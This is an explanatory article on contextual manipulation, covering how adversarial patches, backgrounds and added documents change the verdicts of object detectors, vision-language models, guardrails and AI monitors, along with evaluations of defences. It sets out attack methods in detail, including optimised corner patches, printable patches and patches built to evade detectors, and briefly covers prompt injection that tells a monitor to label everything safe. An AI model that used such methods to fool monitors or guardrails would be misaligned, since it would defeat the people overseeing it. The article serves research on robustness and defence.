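# Contextual manipulation: misleading classifiers and AI monitors by changing what surrounds the target

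## What does it mean to fool a classifier through its surroundings?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as spam or legitimate mail. Many classifiers rely partly on what surrounds the target, the thing being classified, because surroundings usually carry useful information. In contextual manipulation, someone exploits this dependence by changing the surroundings, but not the target, to get a different classification. Researchers have studied the problem in image recognition, in spam and malware filters, and in the language models that now screen conversations and monitor other AI systems.

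Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019), in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, pasted a small square pattern into the top-left corner of street photographs, leaving the pedestrians elsewhere in the picture unchanged. They then ran the object detector YOLOv2 on the photographs. An object detector finds objects in an image, draws a box around each and names it. YOLOv2 missed pedestrians it had found without the pattern, and its average precision for people, a score lowered by both missed people and false detections, fell from 51.7% to 34.2%. The pattern can have this effect from the corner because YOLOv2 processes the picture in a single pass, and the receptive field of its outputs (the part of the input that can influence a given output) spans the whole image.

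The square is an adversarial patch, a small image region whose pixels an attacker has optimised to make a model make mistakes. In *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, Lee and Kolter (2019) printed one on ordinary paper and held it up to a webcam. They suggested that a well-made sign on the sidewalk might hide pedestrians, cars and street signs from an autonomous car.

### Target and context

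The target is the object, passage or action whose status the classifier has to judge. Context is everything else in the classifier's input: the background, other objects, earlier messages, attached documents. Contextual manipulation means changing the context, and not the target, so that the verdict on the target changes. Lian, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Attack Anything*, put the idea into an equation for images:

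x* = x · M_objects + P · M_background

Here x is the original picture and P is the attacker's pattern. One mask M is 1 at each pixel of the objects and 0 elsewhere, and the other is 1 at each pixel of the background and 0 elsewhere. The objects' pixels stay unchanged, and the attacker controls the rest. A corner patch fits the same scheme, but the attacker controls less of the picture.

A patterned shirt alters the target rather than its surroundings, because the clothes are part of the person the detector has to judge. In *AdvTiles*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2026) composed camouflage for a T-shirt and trousers out of small optimised tiles, and it defeated person detectors with an average success rate of 86.2%. They varied the backgrounds during optimisation so that the clothing would work anywhere, whereas Lian and colleagues optimised backgrounds that would work on many kinds of object.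 Limiting how far distant pixels can influence a detection may help against a corner patch, but it doesn't protect against a patterned shirt.

Contextual manipulation also differs from giving the model instructions. A language model reads target and context as one stream of text and tends to follow commands in it, so an attacker can hide an order in an attached document telling the model to label everything safe. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, calls this prompt injection, an attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input to a prompt written by a more trusted party. Prompt injection succeeds when the model obeys, but an encyclopedia article placed beside a harmful request contains nothing to obey, so a filter that looks for hidden commands would let it through. False claims are a borderline case,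 but a line stating that the sender is a pharmacist is context because it gives the model a supposed fact to weigh rather than an order.

### Monitors and their errors

A monitor is a system that watches people, machines or AI agents and raises an alarm at dangerous behaviour. A guardrail is a model with the narrower job of labelling a language model's inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests 22 language models as monitors. Each model receives a task and another model's solution to it, and must decide whether the solution contains misbehaviour. The solution is the target, and the task description is context.

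Two numbers describe how well such a system works:

- Recall is the share of truly dangerous (or truly present) items that the system detects.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that set off an alarm.

Yang and colleagues report the miss rate (one minus recall) and found that most monitors with fewer misses raised more false alarms. The rarer malicious queries are, the larger the share of alarms that are false. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether monitors can foresee misconduct from the early steps of a task, assumes that roughly 8% of real-world queries are malicious. At that rate, a monitor with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% would catch 72 of the 80 malicious queries in every thousand. It would also flag 92 of the 920 harmless ones, so most of its alarms would be false.

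Unlike those two numbers, the flip rate isolates the influence of context. It is the share of cases in which the verdict changes when only the context changes. She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, compute it by running a guardrail twice on each item, once with added documents and once without. They stress that it does not measure accuracy. A guardrail that called everything safe would have a flip rate of zero but would miss every unsafe item.

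### Why context normally helps

Objects tend to appear in particular scenes and alongside particular other objects. *The role of context in object recognition*, by Oliva and Torralba, reviews decades of evidence that people use these regularities to recognise objects. In one experiment, viewers recognised a loaf of bread more accurately after seeing a kitchen counter, and did worse when the object did not suit the scene. Context matters most when the target is small, half hidden or camouflaged. In one illustration, observers see a car and a pedestrian in a blurred street, although the pedestrian is the same shape as the car, rotated 90 degrees.

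Context helps machines too, mainly by preventing false alarms. In *Using the Forest to See the Trees*, Torralba, Murphy and Freeman (2010) consider a system that examines an image patch by patch, with a separate detector for each of 1,000 categories. If each detector raises one false alarm in ten images, the system produces 100 false alarms per image. To reduce these errors, they estimated the type of scene from its coarse overall features, used that estimate to predict how many cars the scene should contain and at what height in the picture, and combined the prediction with each patch's score.

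The rule for combining them is Bayes' theorem, which is simplest in terms of odds. Odds of 1 to 4 mean one dangerous case for every four harmless ones, a probability of 20%. The likelihood ratio of the target evidence is the number of times more often such evidence comes from a dangerous target than from a harmless one. Then:

log posterior odds = log likelihood ratio of the target evidence + log prior odds set by the context

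The posterior odds are the odds after weighing both the target and its context. The formula assumes that, once we know what the target is, the context has no further bearing on how the target looks. Under that assumption, the target and context contribute separately, and taking the logarithm turns the product of their contributions into a sum.

Suppose a camera monitor sounds an alarm when it calculates a probability above 50% that someone is holding a gun. It detects a long dark shape in someone's hand, and guns produce such shapes 20 times as often as harmless objects do. Based on context alone, the odds that the object is a gun are 1 to 4 on a dry evening outside a bank with a history of robberies, but 1 to 99 on a wet evening when the street is full of umbrellas.

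| Target evidence | Context odds | Posterior odds | Probability of a gun | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 1 | 1 to 4 | 5 to 1 | 83% | yes |
| 20 to 1 | 1 to 99 | 20 to 99 | 17% | no |
| 1,000 to 1 | 1 to 99 | 1,000 to 99 | 91% | yes |

In natural logarithms, the first row is 3.00 − 1.39 = 1.61, above the alarm threshold of zero, and the second is 3.00 − 4.60 = −1.60, below it, although the shape in the hand is the same in both. A clear view of a gun is stronger evidence, at 1,000 to 1, and sets off the alarm even in the rain, since 6.91 − 4.60 = 2.31.

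### What honest context can and cannot do

Switching between these two contexts changes the verdict only if the target evidence lies between 4 to 1 and 99 to 1. In either context, weaker evidence never raises an alarm and stronger evidence always does. Honest use of context can therefore overturn only weak or ambiguous evidence, provided that the context odds are not themselves extreme. Lowering the alarm threshold shifts the vulnerable range but doesn't remove it. At a threshold of 10%, the range runs from about 0.4 to 11, so the 20-to-1 shape would now raise an alarm in the rain, but umbrellas would also raise more alarms.

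The proviso about extreme odds matters because, in the system of Torralba and colleagues, a scene that strongly suggests the absence of cars switches off every car detection, whatever its score. In *Contextual Object Detection with a Few Relevant Neighbors*, Barnea and Ben-Shahar (2017) explained why this is dangerous even without an attacker. Their formula divides the probability suggested by the neighbouring objects by the object's base probability, multiplies the detector's own probability by that ratio, and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the base probability is 2%, as in their illustration, and the detector is 98% sure. If the neighbours are uninformative, the ratio is 1 and the answer stays at 98%. But if too small a sample puts the neighbours' figure at 0.02% when it should be 2%, the answer drops to 32%. Barnea and Ben-Shahar therefore ignored the context wherever the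 result was too sensitive to it, reasoning that context should not nullify a confident detection.

An adversary creates a worse problem, because context is evidence only while it varies with the truth for reasons the adversary doesn't control. Suppose umbrellas appear in half of all harmless scenes but in only 2% of scenes with a gun. Seeing umbrellas then divides the odds of a gun by 25, which is about the gap between the two contexts in the table. But suppose robbers learn how the monitor works and start bringing friends with umbrellas. If half of them do this, seeing umbrellas doesn't change the odds of a gun, and if all of them do, it doubles the odds. A monitor that still divides by 25 is relying on the old 2% figure, which is no longer true because robbers have adapted to the monitor.

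### Neural networks need not follow the formula

This is how a careful reasoner would use context, but a neural network may not work that way. It computes a single function of its whole input, and training does not force that function to split into one term for the target and another for the context. The corner patch suggests how far a network's use of context can differ from a careful reasoner's. Saha and colleagues found that an optimised pattern hid the objects, while a plain white square or random noise in the same place did no harm. It is hard to see how such a pattern could be evidence about whether there are pedestrians in the street. Strong evidence from the target may still offer some protection. Lee and Kolter found that their printed patch, placed at the side of the scene, failed to suppress sufficiently confident detections.

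*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) found that language models respond to evidence less strongly than the theorem requires. One test compared the odds a model gave to Shakespeare over Jane Austen as a speaker's favourite author, before and after the speaker mentioned a liking for social observers. The models' shifts in log odds correlated with the required shifts, but with a slope of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 where 1 would be ideal. At a slope of 0.4, evidence of 20 to 1 would count as little more than 3 to 1, and the camera monitor would stay silent even on the dry evening. Larger models came closer to the ideal. The study covered only models of up to about 15 billion parameters with no training beyond the initial stage, so its figures cannot be assumed to apply to current monitors.

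### When a flip is an error

When a change in context flips a classifier's verdict, the flip is an error only if that change should not have affected the answer. Context should affect the answer when it alters what the target amounts to, as when the same password comes from a thief instead of its owner, or when it gives accurate information about a target that is hard to make out. A pattern in the corner of a photograph does neither, so it should not change the verdict. She et al. apply the same condition in their test, requiring a guardrail to keep its verdict only when the added documents do not change whether the query or response is safe.

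They also separate negative flips, from a right verdict to a wrong one, from positive flips, which correct a mistake. Only negative flips do direct damage, though a positive flip caused by an irrelevant document is still a sign of instability. A monitor should change its verdict when the right answer changes, so the goal is not a flip rate of zero. Telling these cases apart requires knowing the right answer before and after the change, whereas the raw flip rate can be calculated without it.

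Even then, a miss is not always a wrongful flip. If a robber happens to strike on a wet evening, not raising an alarm at 17% was a reasonable decision that turned out to be wrong. If the robber brought the umbrellas, the same decision is a wrongful flip, even though the two pictures may be identical.

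## How much do image recognition systems rely on the background?

An image classifier learns from photographs in which fish are usually in water and televisions in living rooms, so it can score well partly by recognising water and living rooms. Researchers measure this dependence by separating objects from their natural surroundings and checking whether the classifier still names them correctly. Most of these experiments involve no attacker and measure how much ordinary surroundings affect recognition.

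### Early experiments

Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, cut an elephant out of one photograph and pasted it at different positions in a picture of a living room. At some positions the object detector missed the elephant, and at one it labelled the elephant a chair. The detector also stopped finding a cup and a book elsewhere in the room. Across 29 images, a pasted object clearly disturbed the detection of the original objects at 20.6% of positions. That figure fell to 4.5% when they excluded positions where the pasted object covered any of the others, so most of the disturbance came from obstruction. The researchers also suspected that the abrupt edges of the cut-outs might cause errors in a detector that was not trained on images containing such edges.

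Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, separated the effect of the background from the effect of pasting. They sorted photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, into nine broad classes such as dog, insect and vehicle. They pasted each object onto a background from another photograph, either of the same class or of a random one. Both versions contain a pasted object, so the difference in accuracy reflects the background. Models trained on ImageNet were 6 to 14 percentage points less accurate on random backgrounds than on same-class ones, and more accurate models tended to depend less on backgrounds. Training a model on random backgrounds raised its accuracy on such pictures by 17.3 points but lowered it on ordinary photographs, where the background is useful evidence.

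Neither study could show whether a slightly unusual background does less harm than a bizarre one. Later studies measured the degree of mismatch, checked more carefully for pasting errors and extended the tests to models that answer questions about pictures.

### ImageNet-OOC1k

Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, built a test called ImageNet-OOC1k, in which the mismatch between object and background varies along a scale. They cut out 12,321 objects from 918 classes, using ImageNet pictures that came with outlines of the main object. To make backgrounds, they removed the objects from 1,137 photographs and filled the holes with an image-generation tool, repeating the process by hand when traces of the object remained. For the main experiment, they made 953,862 pictures by pasting objects onto 260 of these backgrounds, at random positions and with slight random changes in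 brightness and colour.

To measure mismatch, they used the last layer of a classifier, which holds one list of numbers (a vector) for each class. The classifier scores a class by comparing its vector with the features of the picture, so classes with similar vectors respond to similar pictures. The distance between classes i and j, with vectors u_i and u_j, is:

d(i, j) = 1 − (u_i · u_j) / (‖u_i‖ ‖u_j‖)

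The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The distance is 0 if the vectors point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions. Bersch and his co-authors calculated these distances in ten classifiers, put them on a common scale and averaged them. For each background, they then ranked the classes by their distance from the object originally in the photograph. On a background that once held a hen, another bird would have a low rank and a holster a high one.

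All 35 models they tested became less accurate as this distance grew. Accuracy fell by 9 to 19 points between the 25 nearest ranks and the 25 farthest, or 14.5 on average. The odds of a correct answer fell gradually, by about 4% for every 100 ranks. Bersch and colleagues still found an average decline of 9.9 points after adjusting for the size and position of the objects and for the difficulty of particular cut-outs and backgrounds. They also measured the contrast along the pasted edges in a separate sample. It explained almost none of the trend, so the edges that worried Rosenfeld do not account for the result.

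Two further tests examined the object and the background separately. When the objects appeared on plain black, plain white or random noise, accuracy was about 12 to 16 points lower than on the original photographs. Some of that loss may reflect how rarely such pictures occur in training, rather than the lack of helpful context. When shown only the background, six representative models still named the missing object correctly 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among the 1,000 classes. Even when the models were wrong, about a quarter of their answers were among the 25 classes nearest to the missing object.

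Accuracy fell by an average of 13.3 points even in the 21 models whose families were not used to build the distance scale. This is evidence against the test being circular, which is a concern because the scale comes from classifiers. The choice of scale does matter, though. When the researchers measured distance by the visual similarity of example photographs, or by the classes' positions in a dictionary-like hierarchy, accuracy first fell and then rose as distance increased. This may be because, when two class vectors point in opposite directions, features that raise one class's score lower the other's, so a background typical of the first class lowers the second's score. Distances based on visual similarity or the hierarchy do not capture this opposition.

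The average also hides large differences between backgrounds. On 76 of the 260, accuracy tended to rise with distance instead of falling. Natural scenes caused most of the drop in accuracy, while rooms, roads and other human environments more often showed the reverse trend. Perhaps this is because people expect, and photographs show, a wider variety of objects in a room than in the sea, but Bersch and colleagues do not identify the cause.

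### Objects found but lost

A background could cause an error by preventing the model from detecting the object, or by outweighing the object after the model has detected it. To distinguish the two, Bersch and his co-authors examined ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. This type of network divides a picture into patches, here 196, and repeatedly exchanges information between them. A separate summary token gathers information from the patches, and the network uses that token to classify the picture. The researchers applied the final classification step to each patch separately to find out which class it supported.

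An error counted as "found-but-lost" if at least 20 patches supported the correct class, which is about the number the pasted object covered on average (a tenth of the picture). Such errors occurred in 14.1% of 75,000 test pictures and made up about a third of all errors. The correct class typically ranked second. In the clearest successes, support for the object spread well beyond it, to an average of 142 patches, but in found-but-lost cases it reached only about 54. In the final layer, the patches continued to move towards the correct class while the summary token moved away from it.

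The evidence for the object was therefore present in these cases, and the error arose in pooling, the step that combines many parts into one classification. Simple averaging did not solve the problem, since 14.9% of pictures were found-but-lost in a related transformer that averages its patches instead of using a summary token. But these errors explain only part of the harm from mismatched backgrounds. Most of the decline with distance came from pictures in which few or no patches supported the correct class.

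Bersch and his co-authors then tried to recover the lost objects by swapping the model's first choice with its runner-up under three conditions:

- The two scores were close.
- The patches supporting the runner-up formed a tighter cluster, as patches showing a single object would.
- The two classes were far apart on the distance scale, so that the rule would not swap one breed of dog for another.

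The rule corrected 4,705 errors, 4,277 of them found-but-lost, and spoiled 456 correct answers. The net gain was 4,249 pictures out of 75,000, or 5.7 points. This figure is optimistic because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same pictures. With the same thresholds, four other transformers gained only 0.9 to 1.9 points. On the smallest, the rule spoiled more correct answers than it recovered found-but-lost objects, and it produced a net gain only because it happened to fix other errors too.

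### Models that answer questions about pictures

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, are trained on far more varied data than an ImageNet classifier, but the scene still influences their answers. *ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples from GPT-5. The model failed to recognise a prominent train in an office, where a train is unlikely, and reported a nonexistent sports ball on a baseball field, where a ball is likely.

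The benchmark contains 1,000 questions about objects that are present but unexpected and 1,000 about objects that are absent but plausible. GPT-5 found 70.9% of the unexpected objects and wrongly reported 11.4% of the absent ones. Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro, a detector that searches for any object named in words, reported objects more readily, so it found 91.7% of the unexpected objects but also wrongly reported 44.9% of the absent ones.

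Object size alone cannot explain why GPT-5 misses unexpected objects more often than expected ones. Li and colleagues compared objects of similar size in their benchmark and in POPE, an older test whose objects usually suit the scene. GPT-5's recall was about 10 points lower on their benchmark for both large objects (84.3% against 94.3%) and small ones (67.9% against 78.2%). Blur and partial obstruction might still explain the gap. Extra training on 600 similar questions helped one open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, mainly by making it less prone to reporting objects that weren't there. Its rate of correct answers about absent objects rose from 84.7% to 89.8%, but its recall for present ones rose only from 74.6% to 75.9%.

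Other tests also show that expectations often override what is in the picture. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 correctly answered 97.1% of questions about whether objects were present in original pictures but only 57.7% for altered ones, and 36.5% of its answers on the altered pictures matched the usual expectation. In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) found that ten models had trouble even with common kinds of object when these were only loosely related to the scene or had an unusual form. But they had selected cases that other image-and-text models scored poorly, so their test was difficult by design. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) reports systematic failures on objects that break the usual patterns of co-occurrence.

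In *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025) examined when context helps and when it hurts. They replaced an object in each photograph with one that suited the scene well, moderately or poorly, and asked six models to name the object in that part of the picture. Accuracy was about 80% for the original objects and for newly generated objects of the same kind, but only about 40% for poorly suited ones. Poor fit did not cause much of this drop, because replacements of a different kind that suited the scene well still scored only about 50%.

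Adding visual noise to the surroundings helped the models name objects that didn't suit the scene, and more noise helped more. When a moderate level of noise covered the object instead, accuracy fell to about 50% for the original objects but to nearly zero for the replacements. This roughly matches the formula for combining evidence, in which context has the most influence when evidence from the target is weak. Many of the correct answers about obscured objects were therefore probably guesses based on the scene.

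### What happens when the background disappears

If context can both help and hurt, removing it should have mixed effects, and it did in three experiments. *Contextual Inference from Single Objects in Vision-Language Models* (Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig, 2026) replaced everything except one object with grey and asked two models to choose the object's name from eight options. *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) asked five models to count parts of altered familiar things, such as the legs of a three-legged chicken or the stripes of a four-stripe Adidas logo, and then repeated the questions with the backgrounds removed. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar counting test on 16 models, including the more recent GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5, but blurred everything except the parts to be counted.

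| Source | Models and task | Accuracy with background | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vilas and colleagues | LLaVA 1.5, naming objects | 62% | 71% |
| Vilas and colleagues | InternVL3.5, naming objects | 91% | 76% |
| Vo and colleagues | Five models, counting altered parts | 17.1% | 38.1% |
| Alzahrani and colleagues | 16 models, counting altered parts | 49.5% | 53.8% (blurred) |

Both models recognised the type of scene in more than 96% of the full pictures, but they used that knowledge differently, and the background hurt LLaVA and helped InternVL. The multiple-choice format also favoured a model that relied on the scene, because each of the seven wrong options was typical of a different kind of scene. A model that recognised a kitchen could pick the kitchen object without using the object's appearance. InternVL's 15-point gain from context might therefore be smaller in a test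 where several options suited the scene.

The 21-point gain in counting is also hard to interpret, because for flags, game boards and other abstract images, Vo and colleagues sometimes made the background look very different instead of deleting it, which may have made the subject itself less recognisable. Blurring raised accuracy by only 4.3 points, which suggests that a distracting background is only part of the problem. Alzahrani and her co-authors found that 77% of the errors on altered pictures gave the usual count, such as two ears for a rabbit with four. The shape of a leg or an ear often reveals the animal even when the rest is blurred, and the model can then recall the usual number instead of counting. Telling the models that some pictures had unrealistic counts also raised accuracy by only 4.3 points.

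In one test, Vo and colleagues drew grids in which the number of dots or marks per cell followed a regular pattern, changed a single cell, and asked models how many that cell contained. The models were right 22.4% of the time, and 56% of their wrong answers fitted the pattern of the surrounding cells. Prior knowledge of animals or logos cannot explain this result, because the pattern existed only in the picture.

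### Comparison with people

People are slower to recognise an object in the wrong place, but they usually still manage it, as Rosenfeld and his co-authors noted when they argued that detectors should cope with unfamiliar combinations. In the counting test by Alzahrani and colleagues, people who saw each picture for only a few seconds answered 98.9% of questions correctly on normal pictures and 97.5% on altered ones, while the models' accuracy fell from 91.6% to 49.5%. The human figures are majority votes among 25 people, which hides individual mistakes, but that cannot explain much of the 48-point gap on altered pictures.

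In other respects, models and people are more alike. Vilas and colleagues found that a single object gives a model the most information about its scene when it is large, common in that scene and rare elsewhere, and earlier experiments had found the same in people. Merlo and colleagues found that one model directed more of its internal attention to objects that suited the scene very well or very badly than to those in between. Eye-tracking research has found a similar pattern in where people look. However, the model still misnamed some of the poorly suited objects that received extra attention.

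### Averages and worst cases

All these figures are averages over backgrounds that nobody selected to defeat a particular model. An attacker needs only one background that works. Suppose each background has a 5% chance of causing an error on a given object, independently of the others. An attacker who can try 40 backgrounds has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.95^40) of finding at least one that works, although the average error rate is still 5%.

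Real backgrounds are not independent, but Xiao and colleagues found a similar gap between the average and the worst case. Random backgrounds reduced their models' accuracy by 6 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model and its training data. But for 87.5% of the objects, they found at least one background that made the classifier predict the background's class instead. Some backgrounds worked on many objects, and the most effective insect background made one model classify 52% of non-insect objects as insects. These backgrounds all came from existing photographs, and an attacker who can optimise the pixels, as in the corner patch, has far more options.

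## Can an object be hidden from a detector without touching it?

An attacker who can design pixels can hide an object by changing another part of the image, without searching for a background that happens to mislead the detector. Saha and colleagues did this with the corner patch, a single optimised square that hid many of the objects elsewhere in a photograph, but they worked only with image files. Hiding an object from a real camera by placing a printed pattern near it is harder, and few researchers have tried it.

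### How a corner can influence the whole picture

Early object detectors such as R-CNN picked out regions of a picture that might contain an object and ran a neural network on each region separately, so pixels outside a region had no influence on what the network found inside it. This design was slower and less accurate than the later detector families YOLO, SSD and Faster R-CNN, which process the whole picture once and find every object from the same set of features.

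YOLO divides the picture into a grid. For each cell it proposes several boxes, and for each box it estimates the "objectness", which is the probability that the box contains an object of any kind. It also estimates how probable each category is if there is an object. The score for a pedestrian is the product of the two:

score = P(object) × P(pedestrian | object)

Each cell has its own outputs, but those outputs can depend on pixels anywhere in the picture. Ordinary training penalizes only wrong boxes and labels, so it doesn't stop the network from using distant pixels to get them right.

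Saha and colleagues adjusted the patch's pixels step by step to increase the detector's error on one chosen category, summed over all the grid cells that contained an object of that category. After each step, they clipped the pixel values to the valid range for an image. They lowered only the category probability, not the objectness score, so the detector could still detect an object without classifying it as a pedestrian.

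The patch measured 100 by 100 pixels in a picture of 416 by 416, or 5.8% of the area, and was always in the top-left corner. The researchers left out any picture in which an object of the chosen category overlapped that corner. They made some patches for a single picture and others for a whole category. They designed each category-wide patch using half of the pictures and tested it on the other half.

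### How to score a hidden object

Researchers usually score detectors by average precision. To calculate it for one category, we sort all the detector's boxes for that category by confidence and go down the list. A box is correct if it overlaps a real object closely enough. At each correct box, we note the precision so far, which is the share of boxes up to that point that are correct. In its simplest form, average precision is the mean of these values over all the real objects in the category, with a zero for each object the detector missed. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of these scores over all categories.

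Suppose a picture contains two pedestrians, and the detector finds both and nothing else. Its average precision is 100%. If a patch hides one of them, the average precision falls to 50%. But suppose the patch hides nobody, and the detector mistakes it for a pedestrian with more confidence than it has in the real ones. The precision is then 1/2 at the first real pedestrian and 2/3 at the second, so the average precision falls almost as far, to 58%, even though the detector found both pedestrians.

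To exclude this second effect, Saha and colleagues deleted any false detection that overlapped the patch before calculating the score. The remaining effect is mostly the detector missing real objects, which is what matters for hiding something.

Even so, average precision does not measure how many pedestrians a car would miss. The researchers kept every box that scored above 0.005, whereas YOLOv3, the next version of the detector, uses a default threshold of 0.5 in live operation. If the patch lowers a pedestrian's score from 0.7 to 0.3, average precision may not change, provided no false box moves ahead in the ranking. But a car with a threshold of 0.5 would no longer detect that pedestrian.

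### What the corner patch did

On PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of photographs of 20 object categories, the category-wide patches lowered YOLOv2's mAP from 76.85% to 56.24%. Patches designed for single pictures lowered it by about the same amount, from 76.04% to 55.42% on a slightly different set. The category-wide patches were optimised for longer, but the result still means that an attacker doesn't need to know in advance what the camera will record. However, the attacker must have a copy of the detector to calculate how each pixel of the patch affects its outputs.

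On KITTI, a collection of street scenes filmed from a car, average precision fell from 59.0% to 31.8% for cars and by 17.5 points to 34.2% for people. Both falls were larger than on PASCAL VOC, where cars lost 19 points and people 10. The detector was trained on PASCAL VOC photographs and was less accurate on street scenes even without a patch, so its evidence for each car or person there may have been weaker and easier to override.

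Attacking objectness instead of the category probability worked about as well, lowering mAP by 17.5 points after a longer optimisation. A distant patch seems less able to make the detector give objects a particular wrong label. When Saha and colleagues tried to get every object in a picture labelled as, for example, a sheep, and scored the false labels as correct, mAP rose from zero to only 18.61%.

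### Does the patch exploit the scene?

Saha and colleagues attributed the attack to contextual reasoning, because the detector uses the surrounding objects and the scene as well as the object itself. But ordinary changes in the corner barely affected detection. The mAP was 76.04% without a patch, 76.33% with a white square, 76.20% with random noise, and 75.93% with an ordinary out-of-context patch. We might expect larger effects if the detector were making sensible inferences from the scene, although a small patch in the corner may carry little information about the scene anyway.

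The differences between categories don't fit the explanation neatly either. Under the category-wide patches, aeroplanes lost 50 points and trains 46, as one might expect of objects that nearly always appear against the sky or on rails. But sofas lost only 5 points and dining tables 0.3, even though they are just as typical of living rooms and dining rooms.

One of the defences supports the researchers' explanation better. They trained a version of YOLOv2 on photographs with an object pasted in from another photograph, so that the scene was a less reliable guide to the objects in it. The corner patch then lowered the model's mAP by 5.3 points instead of 20.6. This model was less accurate to begin with, at 65.67%, but low accuracy alone gives little protection, since another defended version started at 65.80% and lost 16.8 points. Weakening the connection between objects and scenes therefore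 seems to have helped. But the same training could also have helped by teaching the network to ignore unrelated clutter, whether or not it had been using the scene to identify objects.

The experiments show that distant pixels can change a detector's output. They do not show whether the patch imitates evidence about the scene or exploits a path through the network that carries no useful information. As a defence, training a detector to reason better about scenes might help in the first case, but not necessarily in the second. Reducing the influence of distant pixels should help in both.

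### The cost of a narrower view

The most direct way to reduce that influence is to shrink the receptive field. Saha and colleagues replaced the filters in the later layers of YOLOv2 with filters that cover only a single position, so these layers no longer mixed information from different parts of the picture. The corner patch then had no effect, but mAP was only about 59.6% with or without the patch.

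They expected accuracy to fall because smaller filters reduce the network's capacity and because the narrower view applies equally to every object, however large. The second reason fits the results by category. Average precision fell from 77% to 43% for sofas and from 88% to 55% for trains, which often fill much of a photograph, but only from 79% to 74% for cars. A network that can process only part of a sofa at a time has trouble recognising it, because the narrower view excludes parts of the sofa as well as its context.

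Their preferred defence adapts to the size of the object. During training, they calculated how strongly each detection depended on each location in one of the network's intermediate layers. If y is the detector's confidence in an object and A_k(i, j) is the value of feature k at location (i, j), the influence of that location is:

β(i, j) = Σ_k |∂y / ∂A_k(i, j)|

They converted each value into a share of the total influence across all locations, and added a term to the training objective that favours a larger share inside the object's box. The model could then use a large area to detect a sofa but only a small one to detect a bottle. It kept nearly all of its accuracy on clean pictures, and the patch did about half as much damage.

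| Version of YOLOv2 | mAP on clean pictures | mAP with corner patch | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 76.85% | 56.24% | 20.6 |
| Penalty on influence from outside the box | 76.09% | 64.84% | 11.3 |
| Smaller receptive field | 59.55% | 59.57% | none |
| Training on out-of-context objects | 65.67% | 60.35% | 5.3 |
| Penalty on sensitivity to input pixels | 65.80% | 48.97% | 16.8 |
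| Training on patched pictures, brief attack | 70.47% | 50.47% | 20.0 |
| Training on patched pictures, long attack | 64.01% | 41.55% | 22.5 |

By these figures, the smaller receptive field is a poor tradeoff. It scores 3.3 points higher than the undefended detector on attacked pictures and 17.3 points lower on clean ones, so its average is better only if more than about 84% of the pictures contain a patch. The penalty on outside influence lowers the score by 0.8 points on clean pictures and raises it by 8.6 on attacked ones, so it improves the average once about 8% of the pictures contain a patch. It also scores higher than the smaller receptive field on both kinds of picture.

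These averages weight every picture equally, but an attacker will choose the moment when a missed pedestrian does the most harm. They also depend on the strength of the attack. The researchers optimised a new patch against the penalised model, so the 64.84% figure comes from a fair test, but a better optimisation might lower it further. The penalty makes the network less sensitive to small changes outside the box, whereas a patch is a large change. With a small enough receptive field, no pattern in the corner can affect the output.

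Training on patched pictures failed here, although it is a standard defence against other kinds of adversarial example. Each training step requires a new patch, and each patch takes many steps to make. Training with the longer attack took almost six days and still produced the worst score under attack.

Saha and colleagues also tried two defences that leave the detector unchanged, but both failed against patches designed to counter them. They trained a separate network to recognise patched pictures, and it was about 98% accurate. When they redesigned the patches to fool both this network and YOLOv2, the network's accuracy on patched pictures fell to 5.54%, and the patches still lowered YOLOv2's mAP to 57.66%. Slightly blurring every picture raised mAP under attack from 56.24% to 71.53%, but patches optimised to withstand the blur brought it down to 53.25%.

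### From image files to printed paper

A patch is harder to use in front of a real camera than in an image file, because a printer can reproduce only certain colours, and the pattern's size, angle and brightness change with the position of the camera and the light. Lee and Kolter designed their patch for YOLOv3 with these problems in mind. An earlier corner patch, DPatch, was deliberately placed so that it did not overlap the objects, according to *Suppress with a Patch* (2022). But its pixel values went beyond the range that an image can hold, so it could not have been printed.

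Lee and Kolter looked for a pattern that works on average over many pictures and many random changes to the pattern itself:

maximise over δ: E[ J(h(A(δ, x, t)), y) ]

Here δ is the patch and t is a random change in its position, size, angle and brightness. The function A pastes the changed patch into the picture x, h is the detector, and J is its error on the real objects y. A patch that still works when it is randomly rotated and dimmed during optimisation is more likely to work on a slightly crooked sheet of paper in poor light.

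With valid colours and random positions, Lee and Kolter's patch lowered YOLOv3's mAP from 55.4% to 13.8% on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. DPatch lowered it only to 39.6% under the same restrictions. Lee and Kolter suspected that this was because DPatch aims to make the detector report an object at the patch, which a detector can do while still reporting the real objects. Their own objective raises the error at every cell that contains a real object, and that error grows most when the detector fails to report the object.

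The fall to 13.8% probably overstates how many objects disappeared. Lee and Kolter used ordinary mAP, which also drops when a detector reports false objects on the patch, and they observed that the patch attracted most of the candidate boxes. Higher thresholds are somewhat more informative because they discard weak boxes of every kind. At the default threshold of 0.5, mAP fell from 40.9% to 7.2%.

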